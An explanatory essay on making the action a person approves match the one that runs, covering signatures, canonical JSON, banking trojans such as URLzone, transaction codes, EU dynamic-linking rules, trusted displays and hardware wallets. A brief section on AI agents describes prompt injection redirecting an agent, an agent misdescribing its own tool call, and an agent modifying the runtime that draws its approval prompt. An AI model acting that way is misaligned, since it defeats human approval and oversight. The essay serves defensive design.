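# What you see is what you sign: making sure the approved action is the one that runs

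## What has to match between the screen and the action

What you see is what you sign (WYSIWYS) means that when a system asks a person for approval before it acts, the content it shows them is the content their approval covers. The phrase comes from work on electronic signatures, but the property also matters in online banking, cryptocurrency wallets, phone and browser permission dialogs, and AI systems that ask before they run a command or spend money. In each case, a person agrees to something on a screen and then relies on parts of the system they can't see to do that thing and nothing else.

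### One payment in five stages

Suppose a customer owes a plumber 480 euros and pays through her bank's website on a laptop. The payment passes through five stages, and an error or attack at any of them can make what the bank does differ from what she reads.

1. Preparation. The customer fills in a form, and software on the laptop builds a payment order from it, with an account number, an amount and a date. Malicious software could build two orders, one for the confirmation page with the plumber's account and one for the bank with a thief's. Nothing she reads after that concerns the order the bank will receive.
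2. Rendering. A program turns the data of the order into words and figures. Suppose it prints the payee's name and leaves out the account number. An order to the plumber and an order to a thief who has entered the plumber's name then produce the same text.
3. Display. The finished text still has to reach the screen. Another program with permission to draw over other windows can cover the amount with a different one, although the rendering underneath is correct.
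4. Answer. The customer presses "Confirm" and software records a yes. A program on the laptop can generate the same press without her, or a page can slide the button under her finger while she is tapping something else.
5. Execution. The bank carries out an order. If it stored only the fact of her yes, and not which order the yes was for, anyone who can change the order in the meantime gets the changed version paid.

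The laptop is the host here, the machine where the action is prepared and which an attacker may control. The approved action is what the customer agreed to, and the executed action is what the bank then does.

*How "What You See Is What You Sign" works*, a guest article by Kjærsgaard, a manager at the signing-software company Cryptomathic, divides the process differently, into preparing the document, viewing it, approving it, creating the signature and executing the terms. Splitting the viewing step into rendering and display is useful because faults in the two need different fixes. A programmer can fix a rendering that omits the account number, but even a correct rendering doesn't help if another program controls the screen.

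### Digests, signatures and canonical form

Computers usually check that the executed action matches the approved one with a hash function, which computes a short string of fixed length, called a digest, from data of any length. The same data always gives the same digest, and changing one digit of the account number gives a completely different one. Two inputs could share a digest, since there are more possible inputs than digests, but for a sound hash function nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair. The bank can store the digest of the order the customer approved, compute the digest of the order it is about to execute, and refuse if they differ. This is a simple case of binding, which means tying an approval to one exact action so that nobody can use it for another.

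A digital signature ties a digest to the holder of a key. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the US federal government's signature standard, each signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a matching public key, which anyone may know. The signer's software commonly hashes the message first, then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. A verifier hashes the message with the same function and checks the signature against the resulting digest and the claimed signer's public key. According to NIST's overview page *Digital Signatures*, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

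Digests and signatures both work on bytes, and the same payment order can be written in bytes in many ways. In JSON, a text format that many web services use to exchange data, `{"payee": "Plumber", "amount": 480.00}` and `{"amount":480,"payee":"Plumber"}` mean the same thing, but their digests differ, so a bank that compared them would reject a legitimate payment. A canonical form prevents this by fixing one encoding for each action, so that the same action always gives the same bytes. *RFC 8785*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, specifies one for JSON. Software that follows it removes the whitespace between elements, writes every number and string in a single prescribed way (4.50 becomes 4.5, and 2e-3 becomes 0.002), sorts the named fields, and encodes the result in UTF-8, a standard mapping of characters to bytes. These steps turn the first order above into the second.

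Some seemingly minor rules in this specification matter a good deal for approvals. One forbids two fields with the same name. Without it, an order could contain two payees, and the display program could show the first while the bank paid the last, even though both read the same bytes. Another rule concerns large numbers. The scheme's number format is exact for whole numbers only up to about nine quadrillion. Above that, two different amounts can round to the same bytes and share a digest, so Rundgren and colleagues recommend writing such numbers as text. Amounts this large are not unusual. When software counts ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, in its smallest unit, one ether is a one followed by eighteen zeros.

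### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature proves which bytes a key signed, but not what the signer's screen displayed. A verifier checks it using only the public key, the message and the signature. Suppose a customer's key has signed an order that pays a thief. She may have read the thief's account number and agreed to it, or she may have read her plumber's while her laptop signed the order to the thief. The key and the signed bytes are the same in both cases, so the signature is equally valid and a verifier cannot tell from it which one happened.

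Schneier (2000), in *CRYPTO-GRAM, November 15, 2000*, warned that a rogue signing program could display one message and sign another. Legislatures were writing digital signatures into law at the time. To sign a message in PGP, a program for signing and encrypting email, he chose a menu item, typed a passphrase and clicked "OK", then had to trust the program to do the rest. "I am not signing anything; my computer is," he wrote. He did not think the obvious fixes would work. Checking the signature afterwards on the same computer means trusting the computer that may be compromised, and a secure module that holds the key still depends on that computer for its input and output.

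At the time, there was hope that smart cards could serve as the secure module. A smart card protects the key from theft, but by itself it will sign whatever the machine passes to it. Stabell-Kulø, Arild and Myrvang addressed this problem for a card whose reader is attached to a machine the user cannot trust. They added an online verification server, a substitution table and a one-time pad (a secret key used only once). With this system, the server and the untrusted machine would have to collude to get a signature on data the user did not intend to sign. They called the result practical but "slightly awkward".

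Even on an uncompromised machine, what the screen shows can differ from the bytes being signed. *Trustworthiness of signed data* (Švéda, 2002) describes five layers in an electronic document: the ones and zeros, the decoded text, the logical structure, the viewable form, and the pixels. The signature's guarantees apply to the ones and zeros, but the person sees only the pixels. Word processor settings, for example, can hide or reveal annotations and hidden text without changing the signed bytes.

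*Self-Contained Digitally Signed Documents* (Soderstrom, 2014) proposes signing a well-defined visual impression of the document, which removes much of the doubt about rendering. But a compromised host can sign an image that it never displayed. A bank also needs the account number as data to carry out a payment, so somebody still has to establish that the data and the image agree.

Schneier's view that a signature doesn't really mean anything about the signer's intentions seems too strong for ordinary cases, where the computer is working properly and a signature is decent evidence that its owner meant to sign. But he is right about disputed cases, where the state of the computer is itself in question. The NIST standard is compatible with this, since it offers a signature as evidence that the claimed signatory generated it but adds that using a conforming product does not guarantee the security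 of the overall system.

### Where the phrase comes from

The slogan dates from 1998. Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?* credits it to the company's founder, Peter Landrock, and its chief technology officer, Torben Pedersen, who used the phrase, with a question mark, in the title of an article that year. The company has an interest in claiming the credit, and the idea clearly had more than one source. Švéda traces the principles to SEMPER, a large European research project on electronic commerce, and Weber presented *See What You Sign*, a paper on secure implementations of digital signatures, at a conference in Antwerp in May 1998. By 2001 the phrase was the title of a paper by Scheibelhofer, *What You See Is What You Sign*, on displaying documents in XML, a structured text format, in a trustworthy way.

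Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues wrote in *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS* that none of the many definitions in circulation was clear. They also called the phrase "intrinsically wrong", since a signer never sees the bits, only one of their possible representations. In their own definition, *doc* is the signed bytes, *F*<sub>S</sub> is the chain of transformations that turns them into an image for the signer, and *F*<sub>V</sub> is the chain that does so for whoever verifies the signature later. *F*<sub>S</sub>(*doc*) and *F*<sub>V</sub>(*doc*) must have the same meaning, at any later time and on any system, but they don't have to look the same. For example, coarser print does not void a faxed order, provided the recipient can tell that it is complete and unambiguous.

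Josang and Alfayyadh (2008) argue in *Robust WYSIWYS* that a signature depends on the integrity of the platform as well as the strength of the algorithm. Because hardly anyone can assess the integrity of a general-purpose computer, they consider signing on one untrustworthy in principle. They add that a failure can impose liability on someone who never agreed, or release someone who did. The definition that developed around this work requires a document to look consistent across computing systems, especially when it is signed and verified. Their method for ensuring this applies directly only to plain ASCII text (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation), which suggests that a firm guarantee requires excluding much of what documents normally contain.

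### Three requirements

These definitions concern documents, which a later reader interprets. A payment or a command has no later reader in that sense. A machine executes it, often within seconds. For approvals of that kind the property comes to three requirements:

1. The display is true to the action. What reaches the screen describes the action that awaits approval, and omits nothing that would matter to the decision.
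2. The answer comes from the person. No program can supply the yes, and no page can obtain it by passing the question off as a different one.
3. Only the displayed action runs. The system executes what it showed, unchanged, and no more often than the person agreed to.

Preparation, rendering and display affect the first requirement, the answer affects the second, and execution affects the third. All three must be met. Even if a bank describes an order accurately and executes exactly that order, malware that can press "Confirm" can still empty the account. Earlier work covers these requirements unevenly. Švéda's version requires that the signed instance be the one visible at the moment of signing, have a single interpretation, and be tied to the document's content, but it does not cover who gave the answer. *What You See is What Gets Signed*, which describes an architecture for signing contracts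 between parties who do not trust each other, does include consent. Its system places a signature only when the person agrees, and only on the document the person can see.

The fax example suggests a reasonable standard of truth for the first requirement, which is that the screen and the action have the same meaning. A bare digest fails this standard because it identifies the action exactly, but the reader can't learn from it what the action does. Blind signing, which means approving a transaction whose meaning the signing device does not show, has the same problem. It happened in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit.

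Whether the screen matches the action is easily confused with whether the person understood the screen and whether the action was wise. Švéda counts a comprehensible presentation among the conditions for a usable reading of a document, and lists colour blindness, language and education as obstacles to it. The concern is fair, but a customer can misread an accurate screen, and the remedies for that are plain wording and trials with readers. An action can also be unwise when all three requirements hold. If the plumber is a swindler who never meant to come, the customer loses the money even though the bank pays him exactly the 480 euros shown on the screen.

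### Which component to distrust

An AI agent is a system that acts through tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or a payment service. The model inside it only produces output, so it acts by writing a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, such as an account number and an amount. The software around the model, called the runtime, receives the call, shows the person an approval prompt if one is required, and carries the call out. Agents also read emails, web pages and files, and anyone who can put text into that material can try to redirect the agent, which is called prompt injection.

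An approval step may have to treat any of several components as hostile, and a defence against one may do nothing against another. The agent is the newest of these components. In online banking, the usual threat is a compromised host, which makes every window on the laptop untrustworthy. With contracts, the threat is often the person who wrote the document, who may have built the file to look different after signing, while the signer's computer is sound. With permission dialogs, it is the web page, which controls its own area of the screen and should control nothing else. With an agent, the laptop and browser may both be sound, but the agent's description of its own tool call may be inaccurate.

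A trusted display is a screen whose content the attacker cannot change, so whether a display is trusted depends on the attacker. Kjærsgaard recommends keeping the document on a remote server and sending only rendered images of it to the browser, and describes WYSIWYS, correctly implemented, as the strongest level of security. This design helps against a file that looks different in different viewers, because a single renderer does all the interpreting. It does much less against a compromised laptop, since the browser that displays the images runs on that laptop. An approval prompt drawn by an agent's runtime is protected from the agent only while the agent cannot modify the runtime. An agent with a shell on the same machine may be able to modify it, and then the host can no longer be trusted.

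## Online banking: malware that changed the transfer and the screen

Malware on a customer's computer can change a bank transfer and then change what the screen shows so that she doesn't notice. Programs that do this from inside the web browser are called man-in-the-browser malware.

Suppose the customer who owes her plumber 480 euros logs in to her bank from an infected laptop. She types the plumber's account number and the amount, then presses "Send". Before the browser encrypts the form, the malware replaces the plumber's account number with a thief's and perhaps raises the amount to 2,480 euros. The bank replies with a page confirming a payment to the thief, but the malware restores the plumber's details before the browser displays the page.

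Encryption doesn't help, because it protects data only between the browser and the bank. The malware alters the order at the customer's end, where the data has to be readable, and the encrypted connection then delivers the altered order. A stronger password doesn't help either, because the customer logs in herself and the malware then acts within her session.

### URLzone and the forged statement

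In 2009 the Israeli security company Finjan described a banking trojan called URLzone, whose operators it had tracked from 11 August to 1 September (Prince, *Researchers Expose Sophisticated Banking Trojan Linked to Thefts*, 2009). The gang stole 300,000 euros from German accounts in those 22 days, according to The Register's *Next-gen Trojan rewrites bank statements* (2009). Its booby-trapped websites drew about 90,000 visitors and infected about 6,400 of their machines (Dark Reading, *New Trojan Evades Banks' Anti-Fraud Systems*). All these numbers come from Finjan and cover only one gang.

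SC Magazine's *URLZone touted as most sophisticated banking trojan yet* (2009) describes the better-known Zeus, or Zbot, as a tool for stealing login details, which criminals later used to enter the account themselves. That gives the bank a chance to notice an unfamiliar computer. URLzone moved the money from the victim's own computer, which the bank already recognized. Criminals later also used Zeus and its rival SpyEye to alter bank pages inside the browser.

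A server in Ukraine sent each copy of URLzone instructions on how much to take and where to send it. The sums varied at random, stayed below the level likely to set off the bank's fraud alarms, and left the account in credit. The money went to "mules", people who kept a percentage and wired the rest abroad. Finjan's chief technology officer told CBS News that the trojan and the bank exchanged requests and replies that the browser never displayed.

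The trojan then forged the online statement to hide the theft. The Register reported that victims could discover the loss only at a branch or a cash machine, where the figures came from the bank without passing through the infected browser. The forgery gave the gang time, because customers who saw the balance they expected had no reason to call the bank while the mules still held the money.

Schneier (2009), in *Malware that Forges Bank Statements*, concluded that banks can't rely on the customer to detect fraud. That is true of a customer who sees only the infected screen. But the cash machine showed the same customer the right balance, which suggests that she can detect fraud if the bank can inform her through a display the malware doesn't control.

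### What each kind of code was tied to

A reader commenting on Schneier's post pointed out that German banks already required a one-time transaction number (TAN) for each transfer. URLzone got past this check, and the reason depends on exactly what each kind of code approved.

The early codes came on a printed list, and the customer typed an unused one with each transfer and crossed it off. A thief who stole her password could no longer transfer money without a code from the list. But any unused code approved any transfer, so he could trick her into typing a few on a fake website and use them for his own transfers. Banks then numbered the codes and asked for a particular one, say the 47th, which made a few stolen codes much less useful. This didn't stop malware in a live session, because when the customer typed the 47th code, the malware attached it to the altered transfer.

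Small electronic tokens that display a new code every minute, or at each press of a button, have the same weakness. Their codes expire quickly and can't be copied in advance, but a code shows only that someone holding the token is taking part. Like the bare yes in the five-stage payment, it isn't bound to any particular order.

Sending codes by text message let banks tie each code to a single transfer. The bank received the order, picked a code, stored it with that order, and sent the customer a message such as "Code 402917 for 2,480.00 euros to account 90817264". The transfer details therefore reached her without passing through the laptop. She could safely type the code into the infected browser, because the malware couldn't use it for any other order. The phone then became the weak point. Malware on the phone can forward or hide the message, and a criminal who persuades the phone company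 to move the customer's number to a new SIM card receives the message himself.

Card readers with their own screen and keypad replace the phone. The customer inserts her bank card, whose chip holds a secret key, and enters her PIN. On readers built to the Chip Authentication Program (CAP), a Mastercard specification, the function she selects determines whether the code covers no payment details, a number supplied by the bank's web page, or an account number and amount that she types in. But the instructions on which function to use and what to type appear in the browser. A forged page can ask her to enter "security digits" that are really a thief's account number, and if the reader shows the digits without a label, she has little reason to suspect the request.

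German chipTAN readers deal with this by showing the customer the account number and amount. The reader scans these details from a flickering pattern or square barcode on the bank's page and computes a code from them once the customer confirms. The malware could alter the pattern so that the reader displays the plumber's account, but the code would then cover that account, and the bank, which still holds an order to pay the thief, would reject the code.

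The thief's remaining option is to get the customer to approve the thief's details on the reader. She may not compare them with the ones she intended. In an experiment cited by Kiljan and colleagues (2016), 21% of attacks with a clearly changed account number succeeded. The malware can also give her a reason to approve. If it can forge a balance, it can show a credit of 2,480 euros that never arrived, with a notice that the money was sent in error and that she must return it. The reader then shows the thief's account and the right amount, and both match the refund she believes she is making.

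### A six-digit code over payee, amount and counter

A card reader and a bank can agree on a code without being connected, because they share a secret key. Write *k* for that key, *n* for a counter that goes up by one with each code, *a* for the account number and *s* for the sum in cents. The reader joins the four values, runs them through a hash function *H*, and keeps six digits of the result:

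code = *H*(*k*, *n*, *a*, *s*) mod 1,000,000

The technical name for such a value is a message authentication code. Anyone who has the key can compute it, and nobody else can do better than guess. (Practical designs use a construction made for the purpose, since merely putting a key in front of the message is unsafe with some hash functions.)

The digits in this example are invented, but a real calculation would work the same way. Suppose the counter is at 112, the plumber's account is 20415533, and the amount is 48,000 cents. The customer types the account and amount into her reader, which displays 738204, and she types that code into the browser. The malware sends the bank her code with an order to pay 48,000 cents to the thief's account, 90817264. The bank uses the same key and counter to compute the code for the order it received, and gets 051966. The two codes differ, so the bank refuses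 to pay. It would also refuse if the malware had changed the amount. Sending the plumber's order again with the old code after a successful payment would fail too, because the bank would then expect counter 113.

The malware can still guess, with a one-in-a-million chance of success per attempt. European law requires a bank to block a customer's access after at most five failed attempts in a row, so the chance is about one in 200,000 for each customer. But a gang can try on every machine it has infected. With 6,400 machines, as in the URLzone case, five guesses on each add up to 32,000 guesses and about a 3% chance that at least one succeeds.

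Customers sometimes generate a code and never send it, which leaves the reader's counter ahead of the bank's. If the bank allows for this by accepting a code computed with any of the next 20 counter values, about 20 of the million possible codes are valid at any moment, and the gang's chance of at least one success rises to about 47%. Six digits are enough only if the bank strictly limits attempts and accepts a narrow range of counter values.

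In this example the customer typed the details into the reader. If the reader had received them from the bank instead, the malware would have first sent the bank the thief's order, and the reader would have displayed the thief's account number. If she had confirmed without checking, the reader would have produced a valid code for the thief's transfer. Both designs use the same mathematics, but the second protects her only if she compares the account number on the reader with the one she meant to pay.

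### Entering the payment on the trusted device

In *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data*, Kiljan, Vranken and van Eekelen start from this difference. They object to asking the customer to enter the payment details and then check them, because people are unreliable at comparing numbers. In their alternative, "What You Enter Is What You Sign", she enters the payment on a trusted device from the start. An earlier method by Weigold and Hiltgen also did this, but it required her to type the details again on the computer. Kiljan and colleagues put the payment itself into the code, so she types the details only once.

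Their worked example is a transfer of 123,456.78 euros to the Dutch account NL76 SIMB 0759 5958 79, at a fictional bank. The device discards everything the bank can reconstruct, including the country code, the check digits and the bank's name, and keeps the nine-digit account number, which fits in 30 bits. The amount takes another 27. The device then adds a 23-bit authentication code, computed from a secret key, a counter and the payment, for a total of 80 bits. It displays these as `swpy-58n6-gnuz-q3gq`, using an alphabet of 32 easily distinguished characters that each encode five bits. The customer types this string into her computer, and the bank extracts the account number and amount and checks the authentication code.

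Malware that changes the account number inside the code still has to pass the same check. With 23 bits there are about 8.4 million possible authentication codes, and Kiljan and colleagues put the chance of guessing correctly in ten attempts at 0.00012%. That figure assumes the bank tests each guess against a single counter value, but in their scheme the bank tries several when codes go missing. A code with a typing error also fails the check, so the mistake doesn't send money to the wrong account.

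The drawback is the longer code. With an ordinary reader and a six-digit code, paying the plumber 480.00 euros takes 29 typed characters: 18 for the account number, five for the amount and six for the code. The proposal takes 39, and the customer has to type 23 of them into a small device that must have letters as well as digits. She also can't paste the account number from an invoice. Using only digits would lengthen the code from 16 characters to 25. If she banks on a phone or tablet with a camera, the device could display a QR code instead, so she wouldn't have to type the code. Kiljan and colleagues did not test the scheme on customers and leave that to later work, so their claim that it is easier to use rests on the argument about double checking.

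Two attacks still work against the scheme. In the first, malware replaces the bank's confirmation with an error message, so that the customer enters the payment again and pays twice. The counter doesn't prevent this, because the second code is new and genuine. Kiljan and colleagues suggest that banks watch for repeated transfers to one account. The second attack is possible because the scheme protects only what the customer enters. If she copies the account number from an invoice displayed on the infected laptop, the malware can change it there, and she will type the thief's number into the trusted device. The proposal doesn't apply to purchases where a web shop supplies the payment details, and Kiljan and colleagues accept that displaying those details for the customer to check may still be the best method.

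### When the bank's app and the approval share a phone

Many customers now make the transfer in a phone app and approve it in that app or another one on the same phone. This is convenient, but it puts the payment and its approval back on one device.

On Android phones, the fraud now works by remote control. The customer installs an app that looks useful, and it asks for the accessibility permission, which lets screen readers and similar aids read the display and press buttons for people who can't. With that permission, malware can open the real banking app, fill in a transfer and tap "Approve" while a black screen or a false update notice hides the activity. The real app sends the order to the bank with a valid code, so the malware doesn't need to forge any message. Other criminals use no malware. They phone the customer, pretend to be the bank and talk her through approving the payment herself.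 In that case her screen may be entirely accurate, but the caller lies to her about it.

### The European rule on dynamic linking

EU law calls tying a code to a payment "dynamic linking". Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires this for remote electronic payments that need strong customer authentication, meaning at least two independent proofs such as a card and a PIN. The bank must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, the code the bank accepts must correspond to the amount and payee the payer originally agreed to, and any change to either must invalidate the code. Under Article 4, the bank may accept a code only once, and the code must be impossible to forge.

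For the plumber's payment, this rules out printed code lists and plain tokens, because their codes stay valid when the account number changes. A batch of payments needs a code tied to the total and the specified payees, and those details are hard to show on a reader with a two-line screen.

The regulation leaves the technique open. In *Definition of payee for dynamic linking*, the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU's banking regulator, considers tokens that accept only digits and therefore can't take in a full account number with letters. It allows the code to include a meaningful part of the number, or none of it, provided that Article 5(1) is still met. A code sent by text message, for example, can be random because the bank's record binds it to a particular order. In *Clarification on where the creation of the authentication code with dynamic linking*, the EBA adds that the bank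 need not compute the code on the payer's device.

Article 5 requires banks to protect the authenticity and integrity of what the payer sees throughout the authentication. A confirmation page inside an infected browser clearly doesn't meet that standard, but the regulation doesn't require a separate device. Where a bank uses a phone or another multi-purpose device, Article 9 requires separated secure execution environments, checks that nobody has altered the software or device, and measures to limit the damage if somebody has. How well these measures work against an app to which the customer has given the accessibility permission depends on the phone and on the bank's software.

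A bank may waive strong authentication, including the code, for remote payments of up to 30 euros, within limits on their number or total, and for payees the customer has put on a list of trusted beneficiaries. Adding someone to that list requires strong authentication, but Article 5 covers payments, so its text doesn't require the code for that change to be specific to the new beneficiary. A bank would be wise to show the beneficiary's name and account number when asking for that approval too, since one misleading approval could allow many transfers.

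### Payee names and the next set of rules

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace much of the current framework. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, as Berryman (2026) reported in *Two EU sites, two clocks*. The text was still awaiting the European Parliament on 19 November, according to Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026). Under the April draft, the regulation is to apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *The New EU Payments Rulebook (PSD3/PSR)*. Even if it were published at the start of 2027, it would not apply until late 2028, and banks must follow the 2018 rule on dynamic linking in the meantime. *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes the authentication rules as refined and more precise about when banks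 must apply them.

The new regulation also extends payee-name checks, in which the bank compares the name the customer entered with the name of the account holder before it sends the money. The Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 already requires this check for the transfers it covers. The check matters because, under Article 74 of the text agreed in April (Council of the EU, 2026), a bank that sends the money to the account number on the order has paid correctly, whatever name the customer entered.

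A name check works well against a forged invoice that pairs the plumber's name with a thief's account number, because the bank finds the mismatch and warns the customer before she pays. It adds much less against man-in-the-browser malware. The name and number reach the bank in the same payment order, so malware that can change the number can also change the name to the mule's real one. The bank then reports a match, while the browser still shows the plumber's name. The check would help if the bank sent the verified name to the trusted display, where the customer would probably notice an unfamiliar name more easily than an unfamiliar account number.

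The new rules entitle a customer to a refund if she approves a thief's payment because a caller claims to be from her bank. She must report the fraud promptly to her bank and the police, and she loses the right to a refund if the bank proves that she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The agreed text also lets the receiving bank return money if it has objectively justified reasons to think the money came from fraud, though a failed name check alone is not enough. The bank must return the money if those reasons are clear and incontrovertible.

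## Choosing a display and an input that the attacker cannot control

The card reader protects the customer with the infected laptop because it shows her the payment on a screen the malware can't change. Other methods also provide such a screen, some without a second device. They differ mainly in how much of the customer's computer has to be secure for them to work.

### Trusted path

In the 1980s the US Defense Department published criteria for rating the security of computers that handled classified data. The criteria define a trusted path as a direct channel between a person at a terminal and the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce the security policy. Only the person or the trusted computing base can activate the path, and untrusted software can't imitate it.

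One threat at the time was a fake login prompt. An attacker would leave a program running on a shared terminal. It printed "login:", recorded the next person's password, reported a typing error and quit. The real prompt then appeared, so the victim suspected nothing. The criteria required a trusted path for login from class B2 up. Class B3 extended this to any other time a user had to be sure of reaching the trusted computing base, and required the path to be "unmistakably distinguishable from other paths".

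An approval needs this protection in both directions. The customer has to see the payment order unchanged, and her approval has to reach trusted code in a way that no other program can fake. The criteria also called for keeping modules that weren't critical to protection out of the trusted computing base. That advice is still good, because an ordinary operating system puts millions of lines of code on the path between the customer and the trusted code, and an attacker who takes over any component on that path can change what she sees or answer for her.

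### The secure attention key and the secure desktop

A secure attention key is a key combination that the operating system always handles itself, so an ordinary program can't intercept it. On Windows, pressing Ctrl+Alt+Delete switches to a screen that Windows controls. Linux has a similar combination that kills every program attached to the current console, including any fake login prompt.

The key guarantees that the screen that appears after the person presses it is genuine, but it gives no guarantee about a screen that appears without it. A program can draw a perfect copy of the login screen without the instruction to press the key, and the trick works if the person doesn't notice the omission. This is a particular problem for approvals, because the computer usually starts them. To get the guarantee, the customer would have to press the key at each request and read the order on the screen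 that follows.

When a program requests administrator rights, Windows by default dims the normal desktop and shows the approval prompt on a separate "secure desktop", where ordinary programs can't draw or send clicks. They therefore can't cover the text or press "Yes", but they can still display a full-screen picture of a dimmed desktop with a prompt on it. Clicking "Yes" on the picture grants no rights, but if the fake prompt asks for an administrator's password and the user types it, the program gets the password. An optional Windows setting requires the user to press Ctrl+Alt+Delete before typing a password, which prevents this theft as long as she never types it without that step.

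Both mechanisms depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and devices. Malware that has taken over the kernel can draw on the secure desktop and press its buttons. The mechanisms are therefore a reasonable defence against an ordinary program, but not against a compromised host.

### A protected mode on the same computer

In 2012 Zhou, Gligor and colleagues published a design that lets a program use the computer's own screen and keyboard without going through the operating system. It relies on a hypervisor, software beneath the operating system that controls which memory and devices the operating system can use. For the plumber's payment, the hypervisor would reassign the keyboard and graphics hardware from the operating system to a small isolated program with its own drivers. That program would write the account number and amount directly to the graphics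 hardware and read the customer's key press. The hypervisor would then return the devices to the operating system.

This is hard because the devices in a PC share address ranges and signal lines. A compromised operating system can reconfigure another device so that its address range overlaps the graphics card's memory, or fake the signal that a keyboard sends when someone presses a key. The hypervisor has to block all such tricks. The customer must trust the hypervisor, the isolated program, the processor and chipset, the firmware that starts them, and the screen and keyboard hardware. She does not have to trust the operating system or her other programs.

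She also has to know that the protected mode is running. If it isn't, the operating system can draw the same sentence, and she can't tell from the screen what drew it. Zhou and colleagues solved this with a simple handheld device that checks which software the computer has loaded and reports the result. So even a design that uses the computer's own screen needed a second device to show that the screen could be trusted, although that device holds no secrets.

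Isolating a program's memory does not by itself give the program a trusted display. Intel's SGX, for example, can keep a program's data secret from the operating system, but whatever the program displays normally still passes through the operating system on its way to the screen.

### Android Protected Confirmation

Many phone chips can run a second, much smaller operating system in isolation from Android, in what manufacturers call a trusted execution environment. Android's *Protected Confirmation* describes a feature, available on supported devices since Android 9, that uses this environment to ask the question. It is meant to hold even if malware controls Android's kernel. A bank could use it for the plumber's payment as follows, going by the procedure in Android's *ConfirmationPrompt*:

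1. When the customer sets up the app, the phone creates a key reserved for signing confirmed text. The bank checks a chain of certificates that vouches for this restriction, and stores the public key.
2. For each payment, the bank sends the app a random value that it will accept only once.
3. The app passes on the text to display, together with the random value, which the customer doesn't see.
4. The isolated environment takes over the screen, draws the text and waits for her answer.
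5. If she confirms, it returns a record of the text and the random value, and the app has the reserved key sign that record.
6. The bank checks the signature, the random value and the text, and then makes the payment.

Android stresses that the bank must check the text because it is the only part the customer has approved. If the app put the plumber's account number in the hidden field, the signature would cover a number she hadn't approved. Android recommends generating the expected sentence on the server with the same code the phone uses and comparing it with the signed text, which in effect gives the sentence a canonical form.

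Android requires phone makers to use trusted firmware in every component involved in the prompt, specifically including the display panel's driver, which could prevent the customer from seeing it. If the phone uses a physical button, the kernel must not control any chip that can drive the button's wire. The prompt must ignore input for at least the first second, so that a tap meant for something else doesn't count. If the text doesn't fit on the screen, the phone must cancel the transaction rather than shorten the text. Notifications must not cover the prompt, and screen-sharing software must not display or answer it.

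Those last rules would stop the remote-control fraud in which malware taps "Approve" in the banking app. Prompts may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running, which blocks a tool the malware often uses but excludes customers who need a screen reader.

Few phones and apps ever adopted the feature. Johnson marked it as obsolete in a change to Android's source code, *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*. He explained that each manufacturer had to maintain a lot of device-specific display code in the isolated environment, and that app developers hadn't taken the feature up. He pointed to keys unlocked by a fingerprint or PIN as a more widespread alternative, but conceded that they are less secure. Bires then undid the change in *Revert "Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation"*, citing an "inadvertent partial deprecation". Android's reference page, updated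 in February 2026, carries no deprecation notice, so the feature still exists, but the revert doesn't address the maintenance work and low adoption that Johnson described.

A bank that wants to use this feature needs another method for phones that don't support it. Malware that controls Android can then claim that the phone lacks support and get the weaker prompt instead. The bank should refuse the weaker prompt for any customer who has already registered a confirmation key.

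### A USB device with its own screen

IBM's Zurich laboratory built the ZTIC, a USB stick with a small display and buttons marked OK and Cancel, for customers whose computers might be infected. *The Zurich Trusted Information Channel* (Weigold, Baentsch and colleagues, 2008) describes it as a cheap device that uses the insecure PC only as a relay.

The encrypted connection to a bank normally ends in the browser, where man-in-the-browser malware can alter the order before it is encrypted, but with the ZTIC it ends on the stick. The browser sends the plumber's payment to a small program on the laptop, which passes it to the stick. The stick finds the account number and amount in the data, displays them and waits. If the customer presses OK, the stick encrypts the order and sends it through the laptop to the bank. Malware can still substitute the thief's account before the order reaches the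 stick, but the display will then show that account. Once the stick has encrypted the order, the malware can't change it without breaking the encryption.

Baentsch, Buhler and colleagues claim that the customer sees exactly what the server sees, whatever the malware does. This depends on the stick recognizing a payment, because it scans the traffic for sensitive operations and lets everything else through without a prompt. If the bank redesigned its payment form and the stick no longer recognized it, the customer would not be prompted to check the order. The bank doesn't have to change its server software, which the designers present as an advantage, but as a result the stick has to interpret web traffic written for a browser.

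The bank must also reject payments that don't come through the ZTIC, or malware could open its own connection. The bank can enforce this if the ZTIC holds the private key that identifies the customer to the server. The customer has to trust the ZTIC's processor and software, including the code that interprets the traffic, but not the laptop. UBS was the first bank to issue the device, according to Finextra's *UBS rolls out IBM ZTIC security hardware to online customers*. Corporate clients got it free and retail clients paid 65 Swiss francs.

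### Hardware wallets and the chip behind the screen

A hardware wallet is a small device that stores the private key controlling someone's cryptocurrency. Software on the owner's laptop prepares a transaction and sends its bytes to the wallet. The wallet displays them as text on its own screen and signs the bytes if the owner presses a button. The network usually requires only this signature, and no bank can stop or refund the payment.

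Ledger's *The Importance of the Trusted Display and Secure Execution* (2020) describes devices built around a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip of the kind used in passports and bank cards. The secure element holds the key and drives the screen, so the bytes, the text and the signature stay within one chip. Ledger, which sells these devices, adds that outside evaluators certify the chip and that only Ledger can load code onto it. The owner therefore has to trust the chip and its certification, Ledger's software, and Ledger's control over updates. Ledger also says that its interface makes businesses "absolutely certain" that nobody has tampered with an operation before they authorize it. A certificate for the chip can't establish this, because it doesn't show that the software describes every transaction correctly.

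In many wallets, an ordinary microcontroller controls the screen even when a secure element holds the key. In 2018, the independent security researcher Saleem Rashid showed how an attacker could exploit this design in Ledger's Nano S. The secure element checked the microcontroller's software before trusting it, but Rashid found a way to alter that software and still pass the check. The altered microcontroller could then display false text and simulate button presses, so an attacker could get the secure element to sign without extracting the key. Ledger issued an update. The attack is a reason to check which chip controls a wallet's screen, as well as which one stores the key.

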